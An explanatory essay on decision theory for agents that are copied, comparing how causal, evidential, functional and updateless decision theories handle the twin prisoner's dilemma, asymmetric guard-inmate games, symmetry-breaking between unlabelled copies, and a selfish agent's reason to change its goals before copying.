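# Decision problems in which an agent is copied and the copies are treated differently

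## What changes when a decision-maker is copied?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. The usual method is to assign a number (a utility) to every outcome, weight it by the outcome's probability under each option, and choose the option with the highest sum. This method leaves open which probabilities to use when a choice carries information about the chooser. That makes no difference for most decisions, but it matters a lot when the chooser has an exact copy, meaning another agent with the same code and the same memories at the moment of copying. The copy goes through the same reasoning and tends to reach the same answer, so each agent's choice is evidence about the other's, even if they never communicate.

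Humans rarely if ever meet exact copies of themselves. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) notes that AI systems may, because others can duplicate or inspect their source code. The problem predates that prospect. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis argued that two prisoners who reason alike face a choice with the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a visible thousand. A good enough predictor holds something close to a copy of the agent, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) refers to a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. These puzzles therefore often feature Omega, an honest figure who can predict or duplicate anyone.

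### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose someone copies an agent, puts the two copies in separate rooms that look the same, and offers each of them two buttons, "cooperate" and "defect". Each copy cares only about its own payoff:

| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| This copy cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| This copy defects | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the other copy does, defecting gives a higher payoff, 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if it defects. Game theorists say that defecting dominates. But when both copies make the same choice, cooperating is better, because each gets 3 rather than 1. Two copies that run the same code on the same inputs press the same button, so the payoffs of 5 and 0 never occur, though they could against a stranger. Four decision theories each treat this fact differently.

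Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the act with the best causal effects. MacDermott and colleagues write the quantity it maximises as E[U | do(D = d), Obs]: expected utility U, given the agent's observations, and given that something reaches in from outside and sets the decision D to d. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It cuts every link that runs into the decision and lets changes spread only to things the decision causes. The other copy is in another room, out of causal reach. So whatever probability p the agent gives to the other copy's cooperating, p stays put while the agent compares its options:

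- cooperate: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
- defect: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Defecting yields 1 + p more than cooperating, which is a positive amount for every p. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and get 1. A CDT agent can foresee this and set p to 0, but defecting is still better because it yields 1 and cooperating yields 0.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces the "do" with ordinary conditioning. The agent maximises E[U | D = d, Obs], which means it chooses the act it would be most pleased to learn it had done. If it learned that it had cooperated, it would infer that its copy had too, for a payoff of 3, whereas if it learned that it had defected, it would infer that both had, for a payoff of 1, so it cooperates. This derivation requires an agent that is not already certain what it will do. If the agent is certain it will defect, cooperation has probability zero, and conditioning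 on it means dividing zero by zero, a problem that *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises for agents who know their own behaviour.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, also leads to cooperation, but it brings back the "do" and applies it to the agent's decision rule instead of its physical act. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, counting every place the function is computed. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other to. Likewise, if the copies' shared function outputs "cooperate", both press cooperate and get 3; if it outputs "defect", both get 1. MacDermott and colleagues write this as E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)], where D̃ is the decision rule. They describe FDT as a version of CDT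 that chooses rules and replaces physical causation with logical causation. The formula also leaves out the observations, which makes no difference for the twins but matters a great deal in later cases.

EDT and FDT agree about twins but disagree when no computation underlies a correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the usual reading, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not compute anyone's decision. But FDT requires an agent to suppose something logically impossible. Logic determines what a function outputs on a given input, so either "it outputs cooperate" or "it outputs defect" must be a contradiction, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no general method for working out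 what depends on such an output, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the older of these two newer theories. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes the agent as an algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensations, and returns an output Y. S considers the programs that the world might be, finds where they run S on X, and returns the Y that leads those programs to the outcomes it most prefers. A world with twins runs S on X twice, so returning "cooperate" gives each copy 3 and returning "defect" gives each copy 1. The slogan "You're all your copies at once," from *Another attempt to explain UDT*, describes the attitude this requires of an agent that cannot yet tell its situations apart.

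Dai's first version picks one output for one input. A later version picks a whole policy, a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make, such as "cooperate if the light is blue, defect if it is red". *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, illustrates the change with a coin flip. Someone shows the agent the result and offers it $10 or $20, but pays only if a simulation of the agent, shown the other side of the coin, makes the same choice. An agent that chooses its answer to each side separately may take the $10 if it expects its counterpart to do so. An agent that chooses the whole policy at once takes $20 on both sides. In the twin dilemma the copies see the same thing, so the policy is a single action, which is to cooperate. Randomising would not improve on this, because if each copy independently cooperated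 with probability q, its expected payoff would be 1 + 3q − q², which is highest at q = 1.

### Terms for the harder cases

The CDT agent's choice depends on whether it decides before or after the copying. Beforehand, an agent that could fix one rule for both of its future copies would choose cooperation, because the rule would cause both to cooperate and the agent would expect 3 instead of 1. An hour after the copying, the same agent defects. LessWrong describes a similar switch in Counterfactual Mugging, where Omega asks for a payment after a lost coin toss and would have paid out a much larger sum after a won one if it had predicted that the agent would pay. A CDT agent will commit to paying if the offer comes before Omega scans it, but will refuse if the offer comes afterwards. Such an agent therefore has a motive to edit its own code before it is copied or scanned.

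After being copied, an agent may know everything about the set-up and still not know which copy it is. Philosophers call beliefs of this kind self-locating, and Milano's *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* describes them as beliefs about where, when and who one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* uses the philosopher John Perry's example of an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building but still does not know who or where he is. A copy that wakes in one of two identical rooms is in much the same position, and may reasonably give each room a probability of one half.

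Indexical values are values that refer to "me". Two copies that each want "the 5 for me" have identically worded goals but want different outcomes. UDT has trouble with such goals. Dai's later essay *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists them among the field's open problems because the form of UDT's utility function rules them out by assumption. This doesn't matter in the symmetric dilemma, where joint cooperation averages 3 and joint defection averages 1 however the two copies' payoffs are weighted.

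The last term is correlation between copies, which means that their choices are linked by shared code and not by one choice causing the other. The correlation can be imperfect. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two agents whose decisions are 80% correlated, so an FDT agent that supposes it cooperates assigns an 80% chance to the other cooperating too. Let r be the chance that the other agent's choice matches, whichever button this one presses. In the game above, cooperating is then worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r, so cooperating is better when r exceeds 5/7, about 71%. At 80%, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8, while at 70% cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting 2.2.

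### The case for defecting

Many philosophers think the CDT agent is right. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and found it unconvincing, states this view bluntly in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his version, the police have arrested a woman, Twinky, and her clone. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Neither cares what happens to the other. Whatever the clone does, Twinky does better by confessing. Mutual confession is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices in which neither prisoner would gain by changing her choice alone. Two rational clones therefore serve five years each, although they would have served only one each if both had irrationally stayed silent.

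Schwarz accepts that result, arguing that it is standard in decision theory for some situations to favor irrational people, and that coming out ahead does not make their choice rational. Which agent does better depends on how one measures success. An engineer who wants to build the agent with the highest lifetime score may do well to build something other than a CDT agent, and Schwarz grants that purely selfish FDT agents often beat purely selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But the best design depends on the environment, since someone might offer poor options to FDT agents and excellent ones to CDT agents. Schwarz thinks a somewhat better test is to compare how the theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and that the selfish CDT agent generally does better on this test.

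Yudkowsky and Soares reject the charge that such problems merely reward irrationality. They agree that a problem is unfair if it rewards agents for the procedure they use, as it would if a mind reader gave prizes for choosing options by alphabetical order. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, and any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. The twin dilemma is fair by the same test, since its payoffs depend only on which buttons the copies press. Schwarz doubts that the test is neutral. A defender of CDT will reply that the outcome also depends on something outside the agent's control, such as the contents of the box or the clone's decision, and that there is no independent standard of fairness by which FDT wins.

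Cooperation is also possible without giving up CDT if, as Schwarz suggests, we change what the agent wants. If Twinky minds her clone's sentence as much as her own, ordinary causal reasoning makes silence the better choice, although with Schwarz's figures the options tie if the clone confesses, because the two sentences then add up to ten years either way. With the payoffs in the table above, there is no tie. For a copy that values the sum of both payoffs, cooperating yields 6 and defecting 5 if the other cooperates, and cooperating yields 5 and defecting 2 if the other defects, so it cooperates in both cases. This is good advice for anyone building agents, but it doesn't settle what a selfish copy should do, which is the question in dispute.

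Opponents of CDT respond with a stricter version of the twin case, in which both copies are deterministic programs running in simulations that feed them exactly the same inputs. The copies are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. Unless one malfunctions, their choices match as a matter of logic. If one is promised a fortune for doing anything its copy is not doing, it will fail, because the copy hears the same promise and tries the same thing. The dominance argument relies on comparing payoffs within a column of the payoff table. If the other copy cooperates, for example, defecting brings 5 and cooperating brings 3. But for these twins, only one outcome in each column is possible. They can get 3 each or 1 each, and a copy picks between these outcomes when it picks its own button.

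CDT goes wrong here by valuing cooperation at a payoff the agent has no reason to expect. A CDT agent that gives its copy a 1% chance of cooperating values cooperation at 0.03 and defection at 1.04, even though it knows that if it does cooperate, it will receive 3.

Schwarz's remarks about irrational people who prosper do not apply to this argument, because it does not assume that whoever ends up richer must have chosen well. A copy can also use the argument at the moment of choice, unlike advice to bind oneself beforehand. A CDT agent that is unsure which copy it is will still defect, because it cares only about itself, whichever copy that is, and defecting is better on causal grounds in both rooms.

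A defender of CDT can still reply that cooperating "would" have had a worse result than defecting, in the sense that CDT gives the word, because its counterfactuals hold fixed whatever the agent cannot cause, including which button the other copy presses. Schwarz says of a related blackmail case that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises, and that may be true here as well. Demski and Garrabrant trace the disagreement to whether an agent with a perfect duplicate is "steering both robots at once", which they say depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". Still, the defence of defecting looks weak for perfect twins, because it relies on a comparison with an outcome that both copies know to be impossible. This objection weakens as the copies become less alike. How well their choices match is then a question of fact, and these payoffs favour cooperating only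 if the probability of a match is above 5/7.

### How copies come to differ

Copies can come to differ in what happens to them, what they learn, and what they care about. These differences do not all affect the correlation between the copies in the same way.

In the first case, the copies are treated differently but neither can detect the difference. If both cooperate, one receives 6 and the other 0. If both defect, each still receives 1. Their inputs are identical, so their choices still match. A copy that thinks it is equally likely to receive the 6 or the 0 values joint cooperation at 3 and joint defection at 1, as before.

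If a note on the wall tells each copy its role, the code runs on two different inputs, and logic no longer forces the outputs to agree. When Dai's algorithm looks for places where the world runs S on X, it now finds only one copy. Similarly, in one version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares formulate, an agent that makes a new observation intervenes on a different variable. They prefer a version that ranges over whole policies, and mention that the choice between versions matters in some problems with several agents. How much the copies' choices still correlate depends on what the note contains. They would probably still choose alike if it only assigned one a blue hat and the other a red hat, but might not if it told one of them that it was about to bear all the losses.

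Copies can also want different things. Whoever does the copying might alter one copy's goals, so that one wants money and the other wants paperclips. The copies may still weigh their options in the same way, in which case each can gain from mutual cooperation. If the agent's values are indexical, meaning they refer to "me", the copies' goals differ without any alteration, because "me" refers to a different individual for each copy as soon as the agent is copied.

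In the symmetric dilemma, an agent can choose without settling these questions. Both copies press the same button and get the same payoff, so once an agent takes the correlation into account, cooperation is worth 3 to it whether it judges before or after the copying, whichever copy it believes itself to be, and whoever's payoff it counts. Unequal treatment removes that symmetry. The copy in line for 6 and the copy in line for 0 run the same code, and before the copying they were one agent that would gladly have taken the gamble. But once the copy in line for 0 learns which one it is, it knows that the original agent's best policy gives it nothing, while joint defection would have given it 1.

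## What should two copies do once they are told different roles?

Learning their roles can stop two copies from cooperating even when both would gain from it.

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a forum post, illustrates this with a "guard-inmate dilemma". Someone copies a deterministic agent, picks one copy at random to be the guard, and makes the other the inmate. Each copy learns its own role and must cooperate or defect without communicating. The table gives the inmate's payoff first and the guard's second:

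| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard gets 1 more than the inmate would get in the same position, whatever anyone does, so the bonus doesn't change either copy's incentives. Defecting still dominates for each copy, and each still gets 4 more from joint cooperation than from joint defection.

Before it knows its role, the agent can choose among four policies. If it gives each role a probability of one half, they are worth:

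- cooperate in both roles: (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5
- cooperate only as the inmate: (−5 + 6)/2 = 0.5
- cooperate only as the guard: (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5
- defect in both roles: (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5

As in the symmetric dilemma, a CDT agent would bind its future copies to the first policy if it could, but it defects after the copying. An EDT agent's choice depends on how strongly it thinks the two copies' choices still correlate. If the other copy's choice matches its own with probability r, cooperating as the guard has an expected value of 8r − 4 and defecting has an expected value of 6 − 6r, so it cooperates when r is above 5/7. The inmate's threshold is the same, and both happen to equal the threshold in the symmetric dilemma. But r may be lower here because the copies have read different notes.

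### Why FDT's published formula leads to defection

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT with this formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P stands for the agent's probabilities, and G for a graph of what depends on what, including what depends on the output of a computation. The letter x stands for everything the agent has observed, a for an action it could take, and V for the value of the outcome. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest expected value. Inside the brackets, FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's model of the world that represents the output of the agent's own procedure for that input. A CDT agent responds to an observation by updating its probabilities, while an FDT agent responds by changing which variable it intervenes on.

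This works well in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see whether the million is in the box before it chooses. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and fills the box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the extra thousand behind when it sees a full box. An FDT agent that sees a full box intervenes on its output for the input "full", and the prediction depends on that output. Let q be the probability that the agent would take both boxes if it saw an empty one. Leaving the thousand behind has an expected value of 990,000 + 10q, and taking it has an expected value of 10,010 + 990q, so the agent leaves the thousand behind.

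This calculation treats q as a fixed unknown, so it assumes that the agent's decision about full boxes cannot change what it would do about empty ones. The assumption does not affect the conclusion, because leaving the thousand is better for every value of q.

It does do harm in the guard-inmate dilemma. The guard intervenes on its output for the input "guard". Let q now be the probability that the same procedure outputs "cooperate" for the input "inmate". If the guard counts only what the guard receives, its options are worth:

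- cooperate: 4q − 4(1 − q) = 8q − 4
- defect: 6q + 0(1 − q) = 6q

Defecting is better by 4 − 2q, which is at least 2. The same calculation about the guard gives the inmate the same advantage from defecting. Both defect and get −1 and 0 instead of the 3 and 4 they could have had. A CDT agent reasons the same way in the symmetric dilemma. The shared code no longer helps, because the formula covers only one input at a time.

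*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* considers whether the two outputs must depend on each other, since the same code produces both. Neither output fixes the other, because a function can consistently output "defect" for guards and "cooperate" for inmates. Both might still depend on some third computation, such as a general judgement about dilemmas of this kind. That link would not affect FDT's recommendation, because "do" cuts every arrow into the variable it sets. Ordinary conditioning would keep the link, since the guard's own cooperation would be evidence about the third computation and therefore about the inmate. A related post, *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, argues that in some problems a version of UDT that conditions is clearly preferable to one that intervenes.

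Mutual defection is awkward for FDT because Yudkowsky and Soares criticize CDT for a similar failure. They argue that a theory is a weak candidate for the correct account of rational choice if following it means abandoning it as soon as possible. If an agent follows the formula as the guard does above and expects to enter a guard-inmate dilemma, it has reason to abandon FDT, because it would do better by committing in advance to cooperate in either role.

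But Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the version of FDT that ranges over policies, as they write in a footnote to the same paper. A reader called Menotim pointed this out in a comment on the post *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*. The post's author agreed that this version seemed to work, and added a note limiting the criticism to the formula in the paper. The author also sketched a possible repair, which adds a variable for the agent's whole policy upstream of the outputs for each role and intervenes on that variable. But the author was disappointed that the paper had not used this version throughout, given how much depends on it. That complaint seems fair, since most readers will take the formula to be FDT.

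### Dai's numbered copies

Wei Dai found this weakness in UDT in 2010, before FDT existed, and suspected that it also affected timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. In Dai's example, Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each must then choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

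Most people would solve this by having copy 1 take A and copy 2 take B, as several of Dai's readers suggested. Dai answered that the hard part is designing an algorithm that finds such a solution on its own, in this problem and in any other it might face. The first version of UDT, now called UDT 1.0, fails to find one because it considers one input at a time.

Let S(1) be the output of the agent's code for the input 1, and S(2) its output for the input 2. Suppose copy 1 reasons that outputting A would imply that S(2) is also A. By symmetry, outputting B would imply that S(2) is B, so copy 1 expects to get nothing whichever it outputs. Now suppose instead that outputting A would imply that S(2) is B, and outputting B would imply that S(2) is A. Copy 1 then expects $10 from either option, so it is indifferent and may as well take A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so both get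 nothing.

The agent does no better if it treats the two outputs as independent. If copy 1 thinks that S(2) is A with probability q, then choosing A is worth 10(1 − q) dollars and choosing B is worth 10q dollars. Copy 2 runs the same code and may well assign the same q to S(1). If so, both choose A when q is below one half and B when it is above.

Some readers replied that a UDT 1.0 agent would succeed if it started with the right beliefs about its own outputs, for example that copy 1 will output A and copy 2 will output B. That is true, but the agent's designer would have to solve the problem first and write the answer into those beliefs.

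Dai's remedy was to have the agent choose a whole policy. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* sets the two versions side by side. UDT 1.0 chooses an action:

choice(o) = argmax over a ∈ 𝒜 of E_P[U | choice(o) = a]

UDT 1.1 chooses a policy and then reads the action off it:

π* = argmax over π ∈ Π of E_P[U | π* = π]

choice(o) = π*(o)

In these formulas, o is everything the agent has observed, including its number in Dai's case. 𝒜 is the set of available actions, and a is one of them. U is utility, and E_P is the expectation under P, the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. π is a policy, Π is the set of all policies, and π* is the one the agent adopts. The vertical bar means "given that". In UDT 1.0 the agent compares the expected utility given each action, and in UDT 1.1 it does so given each policy.

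In UDT 1.0, the observation o is part of the comparison, so copies 1 and 2 work on different problems. In UDT 1.1, the agent sets o aside until it has found the best policy. Both copies therefore do the same calculation with the same information, as they do in the symmetric dilemma, and use their numbers only to look up what to do. There are four policies to compare:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
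|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best, so the agent needs a way to break the tie, such as choosing the one listed first. Any deterministic method works, because both copies use it and choose the same policy. Copy 1 then takes A and copy 2 takes B.

This takes more computation. With two actions and two possible observations there are four policies, but with ten observations there are 1,024, and with thirty there are more than a billion.

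### Whose payoff should the agent count?

UDT 1.0 is already updateless in one sense. According to LessWrong, it leaves observations out of its expected utility calculation, so the agent decides as it would have wanted to commit itself beforehand. Judging outcomes from before an observation is therefore different from choosing a whole policy. The guard-inmate dilemma does not separate the two, and it is a poor argument for policy selection.

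Consider a guard that chooses only its own action but still values outcomes as the original agent did, with an equal chance of ending up in either role. If the procedure outputs "cooperate" for guards, the original agent might become the guard that cooperates, or it might become the inmate that benefits. As before, let q be the probability that the procedure outputs "cooperate" for inmates. Averaged over the two roles, the guard's options are worth:

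- cooperate: 3.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 3q
- defect: 0.5q − 0.5(1 − q) = q − 0.5

Cooperating is better by 1 + 2q. This guard cooperates even though it treats the inmate's action as independent of its own and never considers a whole policy. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* assumes that FDT is updateless about outcomes and still concludes that it defects. That conclusion follows only if V is the payoff to the guard alone, which means that the agent's values are indexical and "me" now refers to the guard. Yudkowsky and Soares probably would not accept this reading. In their calculation for the transparent boxes, they count what happens when the box is empty, even though the agent can see that it is full. An agent that counts outcomes its observations have ruled out would presumably also count the role it did not get.

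Policy selection is not enough to secure cooperation either. Suppose a guard chooses a policy for both roles but counts only the guard's payoff. It prefers the policy under which guards defect and inmates cooperate, which gives it 6. An inmate that chooses in the same way prefers the policy under which inmates defect and guards cooperate, which gives it 5. Each then carries out its own half of its preferred policy, so both defect.

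| | Counts only its own role's payoff | Counts both roles equally |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an action for its own role | Defects | Cooperates |
| Chooses a policy for both roles | Defects | Cooperates |

In this dilemma the outcome depends on whose payoff the agent counts, while in Dai's case it depends on whether the agent chooses a policy. Dai's two copies always receive the same amount, so it doesn't matter whose money the agent counts, and UDT 1.0 can still end up with nothing. This makes Dai's case the better argument for policy selection. Dai also presented policy selection as a solution only for agents with the same code and preferences. The guard and the inmate have the same preferences if each still cares about both roles as the original agent did, but not if each now cares only about itself.

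Dai had noticed the importance of shared preferences years earlier. Dai (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, imagined two copies of one person, A and B, who each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. The person wins two prizes, and each copy's choice determines one of them:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A chooses | A good television | A worse television |
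| Copy B chooses | A stereo | A good television |

The person likes the good television best and the stereo least, but would rather have a good television and a stereo than two televisions. A copy that considers only the prize from its own choice will choose option 2, because the person prefers even the worse television to the stereo. If both copies do this, the person gets two televisions. A copy that thinks of itself as both A and B will choose option 1 and win the good television and the stereo.

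Dai wrote that this way of thinking works because the copies want the same thing. Dai then considered a prisoner's dilemma between two players with different utility functions who have forgotten which player they are. An agent that considered itself both players would cooperate, but Dai rejected that answer as counterintuitive. Taking the other player's choice as given, Dai found that cooperating was not an equilibrium. Under UDT, a later theory, exact copies should cooperate.

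### Copies that must differ but have no labels

UDT 1.1 solves Dai's case because the copies have different numbers. If Omega leaves the numbers out, both copies receive the same input, so under any deterministic policy they choose the same option and get nothing.

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* presents this as a general difficulty. A superrational player in a symmetric game assumes that another player who reasons the same way will make the same choice, so it picks the option that is best if both choose it. The post compares two games in which each player chooses heads or tails. In the penny correlation game, each gets 1 if the choices match and nothing if they differ. An agent playing against its copy can pick heads because it comes first alphabetically, and be sure of winning. In the anti-correlation game, each gets 1 only if the choices differ. The agent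 can then do no better against its copy than toss a coin, which wins half the time if the two tosses are independent.

Swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for one player turns one game into the other, because choices that matched now differ. In classical game theory, the names of the options make no difference to how a game should be played. But two copies can be certain of success when they have to match, and have at best an even chance when they have to differ. The post concludes that superrational theories will never yield as tidy a theory of games as many had hoped, since they violate a classical condition of rationality even in symmetric games, where they ought to work best.

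Readers disagreed about how surprising this is. One replied that the two games look alike only if we imagine one copy saying heads while the other says tails, which cannot happen. Without randomness, both of a copy's options are worth 1 in the correlation game and nothing in the anti-correlation game. Another reader compared the games to reaching agreement and breaking symmetry, two standard problems in distributed computing, the study of programs that run on several machines at once. These problems are known to be different when the machines cannot communicate. Both replies seem right, and the post accepts that the reasoning is correct in each game. No decision theory could do better for two copies in identical surroundings, because any rule they both follow gives them the same answer. The example mainly counts against the expectation that a good theory would ignore names.

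To choose differently, the copies need something that differs between them, and independent randomness can provide it. If each picks heads with probability q, they differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half. They can do much better if they can also communicate. The reader who knew distributed computing suggested a standard procedure for electing a leader:

1. Each copy tosses a coin n times and writes down the results as an n-digit binary number.
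2. The copies exchange numbers.
3. If the numbers differ, the copy with the smaller number gives one answer and the other copy gives the other.
4. If the numbers are the same, each copy tosses a coin once more and answers accordingly.

The numbers match with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the procedure succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ. With ten tosses, that is more than 99.9%.

The procedure needs both communication and independent coins. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* points out that communication alone is useless to exact copies, because each can work out the other's message from what it would send. If the copies share their random bits, they write down the same number every time, however many digits it has, and the final toss also comes out the same for both, so they are certain to fail. This could easily happen to copied software. Programs often compute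 their "random" numbers from a stored value, and an exact copy would contain the same value. The copies would need a source of randomness outside the copied code, and surroundings different enough for that source to give them different results.

### The cost of failing to differ

In *Ah, sh, push it!*, Schwarz describes a game that Reed Richter devised in the 1980s. Two people are in separate rooms, each facing a button. If both push, each gets 10 euros. If exactly one pushes, each gets 100. If neither does, each loses 1,000. Schwarz adds the assumption that the second person is an atom-for-atom duplicate of the first, in a duplicate room, in a deterministic universe. The two will then certainly do the same thing, and Schwarz thinks it would be crazy not to push.

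EDT also recommends pushing, because pushing goes with a gain of 10 and not pushing with a loss of 1,000. If p is the probability that the duplicate pushes, a CDT agent values pushing at 100 − 90p and not pushing at 1,100p − 1,000. The two options are equally good when p is about 0.924. The agent prefers to push if p is lower and not to push if p is higher. But once it decides, it has to expect the duplicate to make the same decision, and then the other option looks better.

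Richter took this as a sign that EDT is the better theory. In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, Harper (1986) defended CDT by letting the players randomise. Harper argued that a rational choice must be ratifiable, meaning that no alternative looks better on the assumption that one has made it. Neither pushing nor refraining passes this test, but pushing with probability 0.924 does. If both players adopt this mixture, each can expect 16.8, compared with 10 if both simply push. An updateless agent choosing one randomised policy for both copies would choose the same mixture, because if each copy pushes with probability q, the expected payoff is −1,190q² + 2,200q − 1,000, which is highest when q is about 0.924.

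This defence requires the players' random devices to be independent, which Schwarz's duplicates cannot arrange. If both copies randomise with the same bits, both push 92.4% of the time and neither pushes the rest of the time, so their expected loss is about 66. A commenter on Schwarz, in *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, noticed the same problem in a milder game. There the copies get 2 each if they choose differently, 1 each if both choose option 2, and nothing if both choose option 1. Tossing a coin would be worth 1.25 if the tosses were independent, but both coins must land the same way, so it is worth 0.5, less than the 1 they would each get by choosing option 2 outright.

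Richter later replied to Schwarz online, arguing that someone who knows in advance that they and their clone will push has given up CDT in its simple form. Schwarz answered that a CDT agent cannot be both confident about what it will do and fully reflective about it, and did not find this so bad. But Schwarz saw another difficulty when p is 0.924. CDT then rates the two options as equal and so gives no reason against refraining, which is a serious weakness because a duplicate that refrains is certain to lose 1,000.

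The best the copies can do in Richter's game depends on what they have available:

| What the copies have | Best they can do | Each copy expects |
|---|---|---|
| No difference between them | Both push | 10 |
| Independent randomness | Each pushes with probability 0.924 | 16.8 |
| Independent randomness and an exchange of ten coin tosses | The copy with the smaller number pushes, and both push after a tie | About 99.9 |
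| Different numbers | Copy 1 pushes and copy 2 does not | 100 |

A signal or a position can serve as a label, just as a number can. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. One reader of *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* pointed out that a traffic light solves this fairly by giving each driver right of way half the time. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. It would work for copies too, if one saw green and the other red. As an example of position, if three identical programs are connected in a line, the middle one has two neighbours and the others have one each.

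The post's author replied that labels have a drawback, because twins in a prisoner's dilemma no longer have to make the same choice if they can see their numbers. This happens to a guard and an inmate who choose separately and count only their own payoffs. Copies that follow UDT 1.1 and count both roles equally avoid this problem. They choose a policy before they look at their labels, so they can act differently in Richter's game and still both cooperate in the guard-inmate dilemma.

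## Why might a selfish agent rewrite its own goals before it is copied?

An agent usually has good reason to keep its goals, because a future version that shares them will go on pursuing them. But copying can give a selfish agent a reason to change its goals, because each copy will want good things for itself.

Wei Dai gives a simple example in the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post about how selfishness could work as a decision procedure. Someone is going to copy an egoist and then let one of the copies choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. If the egoist thinks it is equally likely to become either copy, the options are worth this much to it beforehand:

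- the chooser keeps 1 unit: (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5
- the chooser gives 2 units: (0 + 2)/2 = 1

So before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to give. After the copying, the chooser can have 1 unit of pleasure for itself or nothing, so it keeps the unit. Because the egoist can foresee this, it would do better to turn itself into some other kind of agent before it is copied, and it would sacrifice up to half a unit of pleasure to do so.

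Correlation between the copies doesn't help here because only one of them has a choice. In the twin dilemma, an EDT agent cooperates because its choice is evidence about what it will receive. Here the chooser already knows what it will receive from each option, so selfish CDT and EDT agents both keep the unit. A UDT agent whose utility function counts both copies would give it up, but that agent isn't selfish towards its copy.

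The conflict also depends on which copy the agent expects to become. If it thinks it will be the chooser with probability p, keeping is worth p and giving is worth 2(1 − p), so it favours giving only if p is below 2/3. An agent that is sure it will stay in its original body, and knows that the copy in that body will choose, has no reason to rewrite its goals. It is unclear what p measures, because the agent knows in advance that both copies will exist and what will happen to each. It may have more to do with how much the agent cares about each copy than with anything the agent doesn't know.

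### Paying $1,000 so that a copy gets $1,000,000

The conflict is more costly in a version with money. Omega copies an agent, puts the copy in a separate room, and tosses a coin to pick one of the two. Omega tells the one it picks that if it puts $1,000 in a box, the other will get $1,000,000. Before the copying, the agent expects to gain (−1,000 + 1,000,000)/2 = $499,500 from a rule of paying and nothing from a rule of refusing. It favours paying unless it is more than about 99.9% sure that Omega will pick it. But the one that hears the offer can only lose $1,000 by accepting, so it refuses if it is selfish.

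The arithmetic is the same as in Counterfactual Mugging with a payment of $1,000 and a prize of $1,000,000, but here the person who benefits exists and is in the next room. An agent that values both copies' money equally will therefore pay even after it learns its role, because the copies gain $999,000 between them. Valuing others' money gives an agent no reason to pay in Counterfactual Mugging, where nobody gains anything once the toss is lost. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says a UDT agent pays there because its decision affects both the heads-universe and the tails-universe, which have equal weight.

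An agent that expects only to be copied can just change its values, but one that also expects to meet the Counterfactual Mugger must change how it treats observations. This limits the proposal in *On Functional Decision Theory* to keep CDT and make the agent care about others. Schwarz accepts that such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks this hardly matters because such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

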